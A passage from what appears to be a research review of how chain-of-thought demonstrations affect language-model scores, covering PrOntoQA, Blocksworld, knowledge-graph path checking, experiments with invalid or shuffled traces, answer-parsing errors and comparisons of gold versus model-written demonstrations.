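*ChainSearch* (2026) instead trains a model on the search itself, using worked attempts at Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The word BACK marks each point where the solver gives up on a branch. Training on correct search traces doesn't guarantee that a model will write valid ones. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on correct maze searches sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a working route, and sometimes a valid trace and then a wrong route.

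### Problems unlike the demonstrations

PrOntoQA's demonstrations closely match its test questions, so it doesn't show whether a model could apply what it has seen to a different kind of proof. In 2023 Saparov and other colleagues released an extension called PrOntoQA-OOD (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), it covers a complete set of deduction rules, including proof by contradiction, and proofs that combine rules. A tester can demonstrate a simple proof and then set a harder or different one. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds* takes its demonstrations and test question from consecutive examples in the dataset, so its prompts don't test that kind of transfer.

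In their Blocksworld study, Stechly and colleagues compared prompts on the easy puzzles and also tested each set of demonstrations on the problems it was meant for, which ranged from any Blocksworld puzzle down to stacks in alphabetical order. An automatic checker accepted any plan that reached the goal, so a model didn't have to reproduce the demonstrated solution. Here too, only the narrowest sets of problems showed a meaningful improvement, and it faded as the stacks grew. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

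Taller stacks are both harder and less like the demonstrations, and the study has no prompt with tall-stack examples to separate these two effects. The decline could therefore come from the models copying a pattern, as Stechly and colleagues believe, or from their losing track of a long plan. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports both kinds of failure. Models imitated the style of planning demonstrations without solving the problem, and they made mistakes about where the blocks were.

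Stechly and colleagues' results for GPT-4-Turbo on coin flips and other simple tasks also let us compare hand-written demonstrations with zero-shot chain of thought. The scores are averages over problems of all lengths.

| Task | Question only | Zero-shot chain of thought | Hand-written demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Join the last letters of several words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
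| Simplify a long sum of single digits | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| The same sums, with a note that every intermediate result is a single digit | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

On the letter task and the plain sums, correct demonstrations led to slightly lower scores than a bare instruction to think step by step, which is evidence against the idea that they generally inflate scores. They led to much higher scores only when the prompt also explained that every intermediate result has one digit, and the study doesn't establish why this combination worked so well.

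On longer letter problems, the demonstrations no longer made GPT-4-Turbo's answers correct, but they still made them look more like the right answer. The model used the right letters but put them in the wrong order or repeated them the wrong number of times. Its scores would have improved under a rule that gave partial credit.

### Right answers with rejected paths

Generated puzzles use very limited language. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) applied a similar check to questions about the real world. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. They used two datasets, Complex WebQuestions and GrailQA, which include a database query for each question. They changed each query to return the facts behind the answer, then traced the routes from the subject of the question to the answer and used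 them as gold paths. For a question that asks what language people speak in the country that contains Corfu, the gold path runs from Corfu to Greece to the Greek language.

The prompts had five demonstrations with numbered steps. A program matched each of the model's steps to the most similar fact in the graph. It accepted a trace if all the matches were close enough, each step began where the previous one ended, and the path reached the right answer.

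The paper's main result is an average gap between answer and path scores of 15.8 points on Complex WebQuestions and 16.4 on GrailQA. These are differences between F1 scores, which balance errors against refusals, so they don't measure how often a right answer had a wrong path. The paper also gives the percentages of all questions with right answers and with acceptable paths, and the difference between them is the minimum percentage with a right answer but a rejected path. ChatGPT answered 48.2% of Complex WebQuestions correctly and produced an acceptable path for 35.9%, so at least 12.3% of its responses combined a right answer with a rejected path. That is about a quarter of its right answers. For Vicuna 33B, an open model, the minimum is 64% of right answers. On GrailQA, ChatGPT's figures were 21.6% for answers and 3.8% for paths, so at least 82% of its right answers had rejected paths.

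The program sometimes rejects sound traces. Two people experienced with knowledge graphs checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses to Complex WebQuestions. The program accepted 84% of the traces they considered sound, and 95% of the traces it accepted were sound. A rough correction for both kinds of error lowers the minimum from 12 points to about 7, or 15% of ChatGPT's right answers. No similar check was done on GrailQA, where the program rejected almost everything.

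To save space, Nguyen and colleagues also built their graph only from facts that the questions' queries had returned. A model that reached the answer through another true fact would probably have failed, because the program had nothing to match that fact to.

Some traces were rejected only because they were incomplete. When asked for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was also used, ChatGPT wrote that the cruzado had been Brazil's currency, identified Brazil as the country, and answered "Brazilian real". The answer is right and both steps are true, but the trace leaves out the fact that Brazil uses the real.

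The demonstrations may have encouraged such gaps. In one of the five, the question is which country bordering Bolivia has an army above a certain size. The trace lists five of Bolivia's neighbours and then gives Brazil as the answer, without mentioning any army. A model that imitates this example will leave out the step that decides the answer, and the program may then reject its path. In another version of the prompt, each demonstration also included a gold plan, a list of the relations to follow. The plan for the Bolivia question goes through river basins, which have no obvious connection to army size.

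Even so, adding the plans raised answer and path scores for all six models on both datasets, by 4.3 points at most. The new prompt also told models to write their own plan first, so the gold plans may not have caused the gains.

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues gave six models a finished path and asked whether it was valid. All six scored lower with four demonstrations that included reasoning than with zero-shot chain of thought, by 3 to 33 points. Three of the four demonstrations had the answer "NO". Vicuna accepted 79% of the valid paths without demonstrations but only 19% with them, which suggests that the demonstrations biased it toward answering "NO". However, Llama 2 70B's acceptance rate rose from 28% to 58%, so the imbalance can't fully explain the lower scores.

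### What changed with reasoning models

The models in these experiments predate reasoning models, which now handle short proofs easily. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 384 four-step problems from PrOntoQA-OOD. GPT-4o translated each trace into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked the steps and searched them for a complete proof. More than 96% of the traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contained a complete proof and no wrong steps.

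General models such as Llama 3.1 8B got a similar share of answers right but often gave no valid proof. Final-answer accuracy is a poor measure here because the correct answer to every problem is "True", so a model could score 100% by always giving that answer. Zheng and colleagues also removed hesitant sentences, such as those containing "possible", before checking the traces, which makes the reasoning look tidier than it was. Their problems and grading differ from the 2022 ones, so 96% and 54.5% aren't directly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

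Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, rate PrOntoQA as highly saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. Their own test, ProofGrid, asks for proofs in a small formal language that a program can check. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. The best models often chose a good strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out, which is the opposite of InstructGPT's problem. Models also wrote faulty steps that they correctly rejected when shown those steps separately.

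Planning still fails on large enough problems. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Saparov co-wrote, measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly how many steps ahead a solver must search before it can tell which first step is right. In the Alex problem, a solver at the crucial fork only had to notice that one rule mentions being hot.

They began with an existing set of questions about routes through networks, with low lookahead. The older text-davinci-003 had scored 63% on them with the question alone, 69% with zero-shot chain of thought, and 77% with demonstrations. Adding gold reasoning traces to the demonstrations did not change the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and OpenAI's o3-mini 99%, although both models had to give the whole route and not just say whether one existed.

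Rameshkumar and colleagues then generated harder problems, with lookaheads of up to 800. When they wrote these as proofs in English, the accuracy of R1 and o3-mini began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64. The models only had to choose the next step from two options, so guessing would score 50%, and their scores levelled off near that figure. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, which could be mistaken for ability because there was no trace to check. It wrote fewer than ten tokens per answer on average and was probably guessing.

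The order of the facts still mattered. On routes with no forks, accuracy fell as the route got longer, but every model was nearly perfect when the links were listed in the order of travel. The errors had changed, however. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that no route existed, it had overlooked a link in the prompt (15 cases) or missed one of the two ways out of the starting point (5 cases). These networks were far larger than anything in PrOntoQA. The models in the study, including o3, are now more than a year old, so the exact limits have probably changed.

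Checking the steps of closed reasoning models is harder than checking InstructGPT's. OpenAI didn't release the reasoning of o3 or o3-mini, so Rameshkumar and colleagues could only inspect R1's. For Gemini on Blocksworld, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) had access only to a summary of the model's thinking. A summary can leave out a faulty step or smooth over a gap, so it can't support the kind of grading that PrOntoQA uses. (Whether even a complete trace is faithful is a separate question.)

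### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares gold demonstrations with demonstrations written by the model itself. Stechly and colleagues deliberately left out model-written demonstrations because models are unreliable at checking and teaching themselves. PrOntoQA always uses gold demonstrations, so it can measure how well a model reasons after seeing them but not how much they contributed.

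The way PrOntoQA is graded also makes the benchmark hard to run without demonstrations. The grading program marks any sentence it can't parse as wrong, and the demonstrations teach the model to write sentences the program can parse. Without examples, a model might reason well in its own words and still fail. Translating free text into logic, as Zheng and colleagues did, would remove much of that penalty.

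A generator would make the missing experiment easy to run. A tester could take eight questions and build one prompt with their gold traces and another with the model's own traces. Because the program can check every step, a third prompt could use only the model's fully valid traces. If the model produced no valid trace for a question, the tester would replace that question in all three prompts so that they still match. If the prompt with gold traces still scored higher than the third prompt, the advantage would have to come from the wording or the choice of steps, since both sets of traces would be correct.

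PrOntoQA might understate that advantage. Its concepts form a single line, so only one route leads from the starting fact to the conclusion, and a valid self-generated proof can differ from the gold one only by skipping steps or taking detours. Having one accepted path therefore does little harm on these problems. The source of the demonstrations could matter more in ordinary mathematics, where two correct solutions may share no steps.

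InstructGPT did much better when the concepts were real and correctly related than when they were invented. Its accuracy on the real concepts also didn't fall between three steps and five, apparently because it could skip steps by using facts learned in training. Tests with invented concepts therefore probably underestimate a model's accuracy on real ones, but using real concepts makes it hard to tell whether the model followed the demonstrated reasoning at all.

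## Experiments that damage the demonstrations

If a model scores well because the traces in its prompt are correct, then putting errors into those traces should lower its score. Several groups of researchers have tried this. They keep the model and the test questions the same, spoil one feature of the demonstrations, and compare the score with intact traces (S_gold), the score with damaged traces (S_damaged) and a baseline without traces (S_base). The share of the gain that survives the damage is

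R = (S_damaged − S_base) / (S_gold − S_base).

If R is close to 1, the damaged feature contributed little to the gain. R also depends heavily on the baseline.

### Wrong steps on the way to right answers

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, lightly edited Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic demonstrations and then wrote invalid reasoning for each. In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid trace subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and takes away a 6 that appears nowhere in the question, which also gives 39. Seven of the eight invalid traces still end in the right answer. (The eighth gives 37 golf balls instead of 33.)

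On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% after demonstrations with answers only, 48.5% with valid traces and 39.5% with invalid ones. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the corresponding F1 scores were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4, even though two of the four invalid traces also end in the wrong answer. When the model answered correctly after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were almost always valid.

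Wang and colleagues say that invalid reasoning keeps "over 80-90%" of the performance. That is a share of the whole score (39.5 / 48.5 = 81%), which includes what the model scores without any traces. R, the share of only the gain from traces, is 73% on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle.

Their own counts suggest a systematic difference between the two prompts, though they also consider one unlikely. On 196 of the GSM8K questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. It was the prompt with valid traces on 134 of these and the one with invalid traces on 62, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

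Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% on GSM8K from the same model with no demonstrations, only an instruction to think step by step. Invalid traces did no better than that instruction, at 39.5%, while valid traces scored about 8 points higher than it. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues used only a sample of the test questions. Still, it suggests that the invalid traces mostly got the model to write out steps, which the instruction can also do, and that the extra benefit of demonstrations depended on valid reasoning.

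### Relevance and order

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that mattered more than validity. They split each trace into *bridging objects* (the numbers and equations, or the names in factual questions) and *language templates* (the words around them). A trace is *relevant* if it uses the objects and subject of its own question. It is *coherent* if no step relies on something that appears only later.

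They removed relevance by swapping in random numbers or wording from another problem. For example, text about Leah's chocolates might be replaced with text about Patricia donating her hair. They removed coherence by shuffling the numbers or phrases. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for four models. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic and factual questions with reasoning traces.

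| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid traces | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Numbers and wording shuffled | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Numbers and wording from elsewhere | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

For text-davinci-002, irrelevant traces were worse than no traces. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs under that prompt and found that 15 were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The model was therefore using its demonstrations, since it copied their irrelevance even though it ignored their bad arithmetic.

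Damaging one component at a time produced a less consistent pattern. Accuracy was 35.8% with shuffled numbers, 32.8% with irrelevant wording, 27.5% with irrelevant numbers and 25.8% with shuffled wording.

These comparisons don't cleanly separate relevance from correctness. Changing the numbers in Leah's trace makes its final answer 21, which is wrong for the question above it. Shuffling also creates false statements, such as that Leah originally had 74 chocolates. But nearly all the final answers in the invalid-steps prompt are still correct, so some of the harm in the last two rows may come from errors that prompt doesn't contain.

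### When wrong content does harm

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, ran similar tests on a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. They divided each trace into symbols (such as numbers and dates), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text. The model scored 10.1% on GSM8K without traces and 27.4% with them. Replacing every number in the demonstrations with a Greek letter (for example, "Shawn starts with α toys") lowered the score only slightly, to 25.7%.

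Wang and colleagues object that most of these edits don't make the reasoning wrong, because the demonstration question changes too. If Shawn has 5.5 toys in both the question and the trace, the trace is still valid. But real errors also did little harm on GSM8K. Demonstrations with wrong equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 gave 24.4% accuracy, so R was 83%. Wrong dates lowered accuracy on a calendar task from 45.2% to 44.8%, and wrong orderings raised accuracy on a sorting task from 60.6% to 64.8%.

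The sports task gave the opposite result. The model has to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A correct trace names the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the answer is yes if they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put wrong sports into the traces, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%. Accuracy without any traces was 71.1%, so the false demonstrations took away an ability the model already had.

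The difference may lie in how each demonstration's answer relates to its trace. A model can recognize that 5 + 3 = 7 is an error and still use the layout. The sports traces reach their answers only by comparing two sports, so if basketball becomes soccer in one half, the comparison no longer supports the answer. The model may then have learned to ignore the comparison, or even to reverse it. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that it may actively generate wrong answers, because 46% is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, but the gap is small enough that the model could also be guessing.

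They also removed parts of the traces. On GSM8K, the model scored 10.0% with equation-only traces, the same as with no traces, and 21.5% with words-only traces. The words around an equation seem to help the model connect it to the problem. For example, with full traces the model wrote that 5 dogs have 4 legs each, but with equation-only traces it added 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds and answered that they had 17 legs.

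### Bad logic and broken ciphers

Critics complained that such results came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues therefore used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three invalid traces for each task, all ending in correct answers, and tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code.

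Averaged over all the tasks, prompts with valid traces scored highest, prompts with invalid traces scored slightly lower, and answer-only prompts scored lowest. Results varied greatly between tasks, and no prompt type did best on every task. The study tested one model and one set of invalid traces, so it can't show how much the results depend on the particular errors.

Some of the damage was also mild. In one demonstration, the task is to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )". The invalid trace reduces "not not True" to "not True" because English supposedly doesn't allow multiple negatives. But it still includes the correct rule that brackets come first, the right order for "not", "and" and "or", and the right answer. A model could learn most of the method from it.

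While writing the invalid versions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published "valid" demonstrations for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, −41 becomes −61 without explanation, and −61 × −3 is then given as 123 instead of 183. Another places a walker at (0, 7) instead of (0, 0). The third error is only a misspelled name. The people who wrote the demonstrations confirmed all three. Researchers had been reporting scores with these demonstrations as scores with correct reasoning, and the mistakes had not been apparent from the scores.

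Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) damaged a demonstration in which every step has a single right answer, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The prompt explains the cipher and decodes one word letter by letter. In one damaged version, the decoded letters are w, a, b and i, but the final answer is still "stay". In another, the explanation describes a shift of 13, but the worked example uses 14.

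GPT-4 did about as well with either damaged version as with the correct one. But the prompt still gave the rule in words, so the model didn't need the example to find it. GPT-4's training data probably also included a lot of rot-13, which people often use online to hide spoilers. Its accuracy was unusually high at that shift.

In another, more informative experiment, Prabhakar and colleagues showed GPT-4 the correct steps, then repeated the example with an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. They told the model to think of each letter but write only the asterisk. Accuracy fell from an average of 32% with ordinary step-by-step demonstrations to roughly what it was with no steps in the prompt, which was zero at most shift levels. This suggests that GPT-4 needed to write out its own steps for this task, even after reading correct ones in the demonstration.

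### A scoring program that misread zero-shot answers

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* whether demonstrations still help newer models with mathematics. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, Gemma 2 and Ministral 8B. The models answered all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a \boxed{} command.

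On GSM8K, the scoring program ignored that instruction and took the last number in the output as the answer. This works when the model copies demonstrations that end with the answer, but without demonstrations, another number may come last. In one output, the model correctly boxed 6 as a walking speed, but the program took 12 as the answer. Cheng and colleagues found this rule in two widely used open-source evaluation packages, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct.

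With the original program, eight demonstrations consistently beat zero-shot prompting. Once the program read the box instead, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores. That comparison favours the zero-shot prompt, because Cheng and colleagues corrected only the zero-shot scores.

They then ran a fairer comparison, using the corrected program for every prompt and seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations from the training set. In most cases, the demonstrations still did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and on MATH they usually did worse. The exceptions were small. Choosing demonstrations with the most complex reasoning sometimes raised the GSM8K score by about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions.

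Two prompts can produce equal scores but different results on many questions. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong under both prompts, 92 wrong only without demonstrations and 91 wrong only with them. Both scores would then be about 86%, but the demonstrations changed the result on 183 questions. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the change of prompt must have caused these differences. The content of the demonstrations may still not have mattered, because almost any change to a prompt can change whether a model gets a borderline question right.

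### Masking, shuffling and replacing the traces

Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of each demonstration with "xxx" to find out which part had raised the uncorrected scores. *Replace_Q* replaces the question, *Replace_QA* also replaces the trace but keeps the closing phrase "So the answer is", and *Replace_All* replaces that phrase too. GSM8K accuracy fell with each step, ending at the uncorrected zero-shot score.

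Cheng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly teach the format of the answer. The corrected zero-shot scores support this, since they were higher than any of the scores in these experiments. The masking results alone would not be enough to support it, because they were produced with the old scoring program. If accuracy falls when the trace is masked, the model may be reasoning worse, or it may only be ending its output in a way the program parses incorrectly. Scoring the masked versions with the corrected program would show which explanation is right.

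Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, report a similar link between format and accuracy. They gave models GSM8K questions with demonstrations from various datasets and counted how often the outputs followed a standard layout of quantities, an operation, a result and a closing answer statement. Across five models, the correlation between that count and accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. Demonstrations from the sports task lowered both the count and accuracy. But the closing statement is part of the layout, and a program extracts the answer by matching patterns in the text. An output without the statement could score lower on both measures, which would produce some of the correlation.

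Cheng and colleagues went further than masking by adding noise only to the traces, which left the demonstration questions readable. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, both in standard traces and in traces written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. In most cases, accuracy barely changed for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. One of the shuffled traces begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read" and never states an answer. A model that still scores normally after four traces like that is not getting its method from them.

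Cheng and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights a model gives to earlier words when predicting the next one. Qwen2.5 7B gave the demonstrations low weights, which they take as a sign that the model made little use of the demonstrations. Low weights are weaker evidence than the noise tests, because many small weights can add up over a long passage.

### Better demonstrations and weaker models

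The undamaged traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max usually led to higher scores than the standard eight demonstrations. With six demonstrations from Qwen2.5-Max, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model even beat its zero-shot score on MATH. These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that strong models ignore demonstrations, because the quality of a trace couldn't affect the score of a model that ignored it.

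One explanation is that short, human-written traces slightly harm a strong model by leading it to write shorter reasoning than it otherwise would. Cheng and colleagues suspect something like this in Ministral 8B, and some reasoning models also lose accuracy when given demonstrations. A longer trace from a stronger model would do less harm. On this account, gold traces lower the scores of strong models even though every step is correct.

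With corrected scoring, demonstrations did clearly improve the accuracy of weaker and older models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B). Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them. Size alone doesn't explain which models benefit, since Qwen 7B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 1.5B but comes from an earlier generation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have already learned from many worked solutions in training.

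Cheng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help the weaker models reason, because the corrected program has removed the formatting advantage. Some of that advantage may remain, since a weak model may fail to box its answer unless the demonstrations box theirs. They ran the noise tests only on stronger Qwen2.5 models, so nobody knows whether shuffled traces would have helped Llama 2 7B as much as intact ones.

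### Unused, or already known?

If damaging the demonstrations doesn't lower a model's score, the model may not use their content at all, or it may be able to use the content but not need it because it can already solve the problem. The difference matters for a new kind of task that the model can't already solve. Correct traces won't help there if models never use the content. But if models use the content when they need it, a correct trace could supply the whole method, and an incorrect one could greatly lower the score.

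Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that damaging the demonstrations would have little effect. GPT-4 had the cipher's rule in its prompt, and the Qwen2.5 models were already good at GSM8K.

Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM is a better test, because Flan-PaLM is PaLM with extra training that included these kinds of questions. On GSM8K, PaLM lost 5 points with invalid traces and 21 with irrelevant ones, while Flan-PaLM lost none. We would expect this if training makes the content of the traces unnecessary. But the extra training also covered many other things, so it could also have made Flan-PaLM less sensitive to odd prompts in general.

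The Blocksworld experiments show that models sometimes use the content of demonstrations. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 44 points when correct traces also gave a rule for choosing moves, so the gain came from content that GPT-4 was not applying by itself. PaLM's score on the sports task fell by 48 points when the demonstrations contained false content, which would be very unlikely if the content had no effect on its answers.

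These results suggest that models can use the demonstrations' content but often don't need it. A more direct test would damage the demonstrated steps of a procedure that the model can learn only from the demonstrations, such as an unfamiliar cipher whose rule is not written out. The number of demonstrations may also matter. In a 2026 experiment, corrupted procedures lowered accuracy with 128 demonstrations but not with 16.

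### How much of the gain was inflation

Subtracting the scoring error from an apparent gain leaves the effect of the demonstrations on right answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, that effect was usually zero or negative for strong models. Nearly all of these models' apparent gain on GSM8K therefore came from scoring errors that made the zero-shot score too low. Someone who saw only the two original scores might have concluded that the gold traces had inflated the higher one, but that score was roughly what the model could do without demonstrations.

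In the older experiments by Wang and colleagues, valid and invalid traces used the same layout and closing phrase, so misread answers are unlikely to explain the 9-point gap between them on text-davinci-002. The gap seems to come from correct reasoning in the valid traces, so it inflates a score only if the score is meant to exclude that kind of help.

The same gap roughly limits how much gold traces could outperform self-generated ones through correctness alone. A model's own traces usually contain some errors but are rarely invalid throughout, so replacing gold traces with them should lower scores less than replacing gold traces with invalid ones. On GSM8K, the advantage from correctness would be less than 9 points for text-davinci-002, less than 3 for text-davinci-003 and zero for Flan-PaLM. This limit doesn't cover other differences between self-generated and gold traces, which may include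 length, wording and choice of steps.

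## Direct comparisons of gold and model-generated demonstrations

If gold traces inflate scores, a model should score higher with gold demonstrations than with model-written ones. Researchers have compared the two since 2022, and scores with gold demonstrations have usually been no higher and often slightly lower. Gold demonstrations helped most clearly on tasks where they matched the test questions and the model-written ones came from a different kind of problem. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the source of the traces, such as the demonstration questions, so the differences in score are hard to interpret.

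### Early comparisons

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Auto-CoT, which builds demonstrations without human-written traces. It groups a dataset's questions into clusters by meaning, picks a typical question from each cluster, and has the model solve it after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Some of the resulting traces will be wrong, but taking questions from different clusters makes it less likely that the demonstrations all mislead the model in the same way.

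According to *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (2024), Auto-CoT beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-3 by an average of 1.33% on arithmetic tasks and 1.5% on symbolic tasks. These gains are small and could come from better demonstration questions, since Auto-CoT takes its questions from the dataset under test, while Wei and colleagues used the same eight hand-written examples for four different benchmarks.

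In *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023), the model writes its own demonstrations, questions included, and then uses them to answer the test question, so the prompt contains no training data. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) say in *Not the Example, but the Process* that such self-written examples often match or beat human ones. But this comparison, too, changes the questions along with the reasoning traces.

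Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, changed the traces but kept the same questions. (The lead author is not the Wang who tested invalid reasoning.) They wrote traces for four to six training questions per task. Then they showed PaLM all but one of these as demonstrations and sampled 1,024 new traces for the remaining question. They replaced that question's human trace in the prompt with one of the samples that ended in the correct answer.

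On four language tasks, the sampled traces often led to higher accuracy than the human ones, although results varied a lot from one sample to the next. On three of the four, human traces led to lower accuracy than no traces. Differences in correctness can't easily explain these results. In one task, for example, the model must decide whether "approach" means the same thing in "approach a task" and "approach the city", and the human and sampled traces give almost the same two definitions.

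Wang and colleagues also took majority votes over 40 outputs. In one version they shuffled the order of the human-written demonstrations between outputs, and in another they swapped in sampled traces. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing either with a single answer. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 59.6% with human traces and 58.9% with sampled ones, a difference of about nine questions. On the "approach" task, it scored 67.6% with no traces, 62.1% with human traces, 66.5% with one sampled trace per prompt, and 72.1% with all traces sampled. The source of the traces made no visible difference on GSM8K, but replacing just one trace per prompt would reveal only a large effect.

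### Dataset solutions against the model's own

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, using prompts with 16 to 128 demonstrations. They sampled ten traces from a model for each training question and built one set from traces with correct final answers, one from traces with wrong final answers, and an unfiltered one from the first trace sampled for each question. They compared these with the dataset's own solutions and with traces from a stronger model. For Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, they used only the unfiltered set because Qwen3 rarely got the training questions wrong.

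The models' own traces did best overall. Chung and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a new sample of demonstrations in five random orders. The table shows average accuracy on two subjects from the MATH benchmark, first with the dataset's solutions and then with the model's own traces.

| Model and subject | Own traces | 16 shown | 32 shown | 64 shown | 128 shown (90 for geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
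| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Unfiltered | 86.3 / 89.3 | 88.1 / 92.2 | 88.9 / 93.3 | 91.2 / 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Unfiltered | 83.5 / 83.6 | 85.2 / 87.4 | 88.0 / 91.1 | 86.9 / 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | All wrong | 58.4 / 61.1 | 59.0 / 59.7 | 57.7 / 60.8 | 57.4 / 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | All wrong | 23.6 / 35.6 | 22.2 / 35.9 | 26.0 / 35.6 | 32.8 / 36.1 |

The model's own traces did better than the dataset's solutions in all 16 comparisons, including the eight where every model-generated demonstration ended in a wrong answer. A trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly good steps, so this doesn't mean that bad reasoning works as well as good reasoning in demonstrations. Keeping only wrong answers also favours harder questions, which may have helped. But the unfiltered traces, which don't have that problem, also did better than the dataset's solutions.

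Llama's gap of up to 14 points needs more caution. Its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 8 points across the five orders with the dataset's solutions, compared with 1 to 2 points with its own traces, so some orders may have lowered its scores. These results also lack a zero-shot score, so they don't show whether either set of demonstrations improved the model's performance.

Chung and colleagues conclude that a model's own traces help less as models get stronger. The geometry results fit that conclusion, since Llama gained far more than Qwen2.5-14B. In number theory, however, Qwen3-14B gained 3.0 to 4.5 points from its own traces, while the weaker Qwen3-8B gained only 0.2 to 3.0.

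Qwen3-8B did better with traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B than with its own when the prompt had 16 demonstrations (86.3% against 83.6%) or 32 (89.6% against 87.4%), but much worse when it had 128 (81.2% against 88.5%). Few benchmarks use more than eight demonstrations, so the results from the shorter prompts are probably more relevant to ordinary testing.

The stronger model's traces also beat the dataset's solutions in seven of eight comparisons. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama scored 23.6% using the dataset's solutions, 33.5% using another model's traces and 35.6% using its own. Most of the gap was therefore between the dataset's solutions and model-generated traces, rather than between the two models' traces. When Chung and colleagues later studied the order of demonstrations, they chose the dataset's solutions to avoid harm from low-quality generated traces, although their own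 results suggest that generated traces usually work better.

### Whether the models used the dataset's solutions

Gold traces may have performed poorly because the models did not use them. To test this, Chung and colleagues kept every demonstration question and final answer but replaced all the traces with a copy of the first one. A prompt with 128 demonstrations then contained the same trace 128 times, nearly always paired with a question it did not address.

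With 16 geometry demonstrations, the copies did not lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% with either prompt, and Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with the proper traces and 67.0% with the copies. With 128 demonstrations, the copies lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.07% to 70.56% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.01% to 65.76%. Chung and colleagues take the drops as direct evidence that models absorb the demonstrated procedures.

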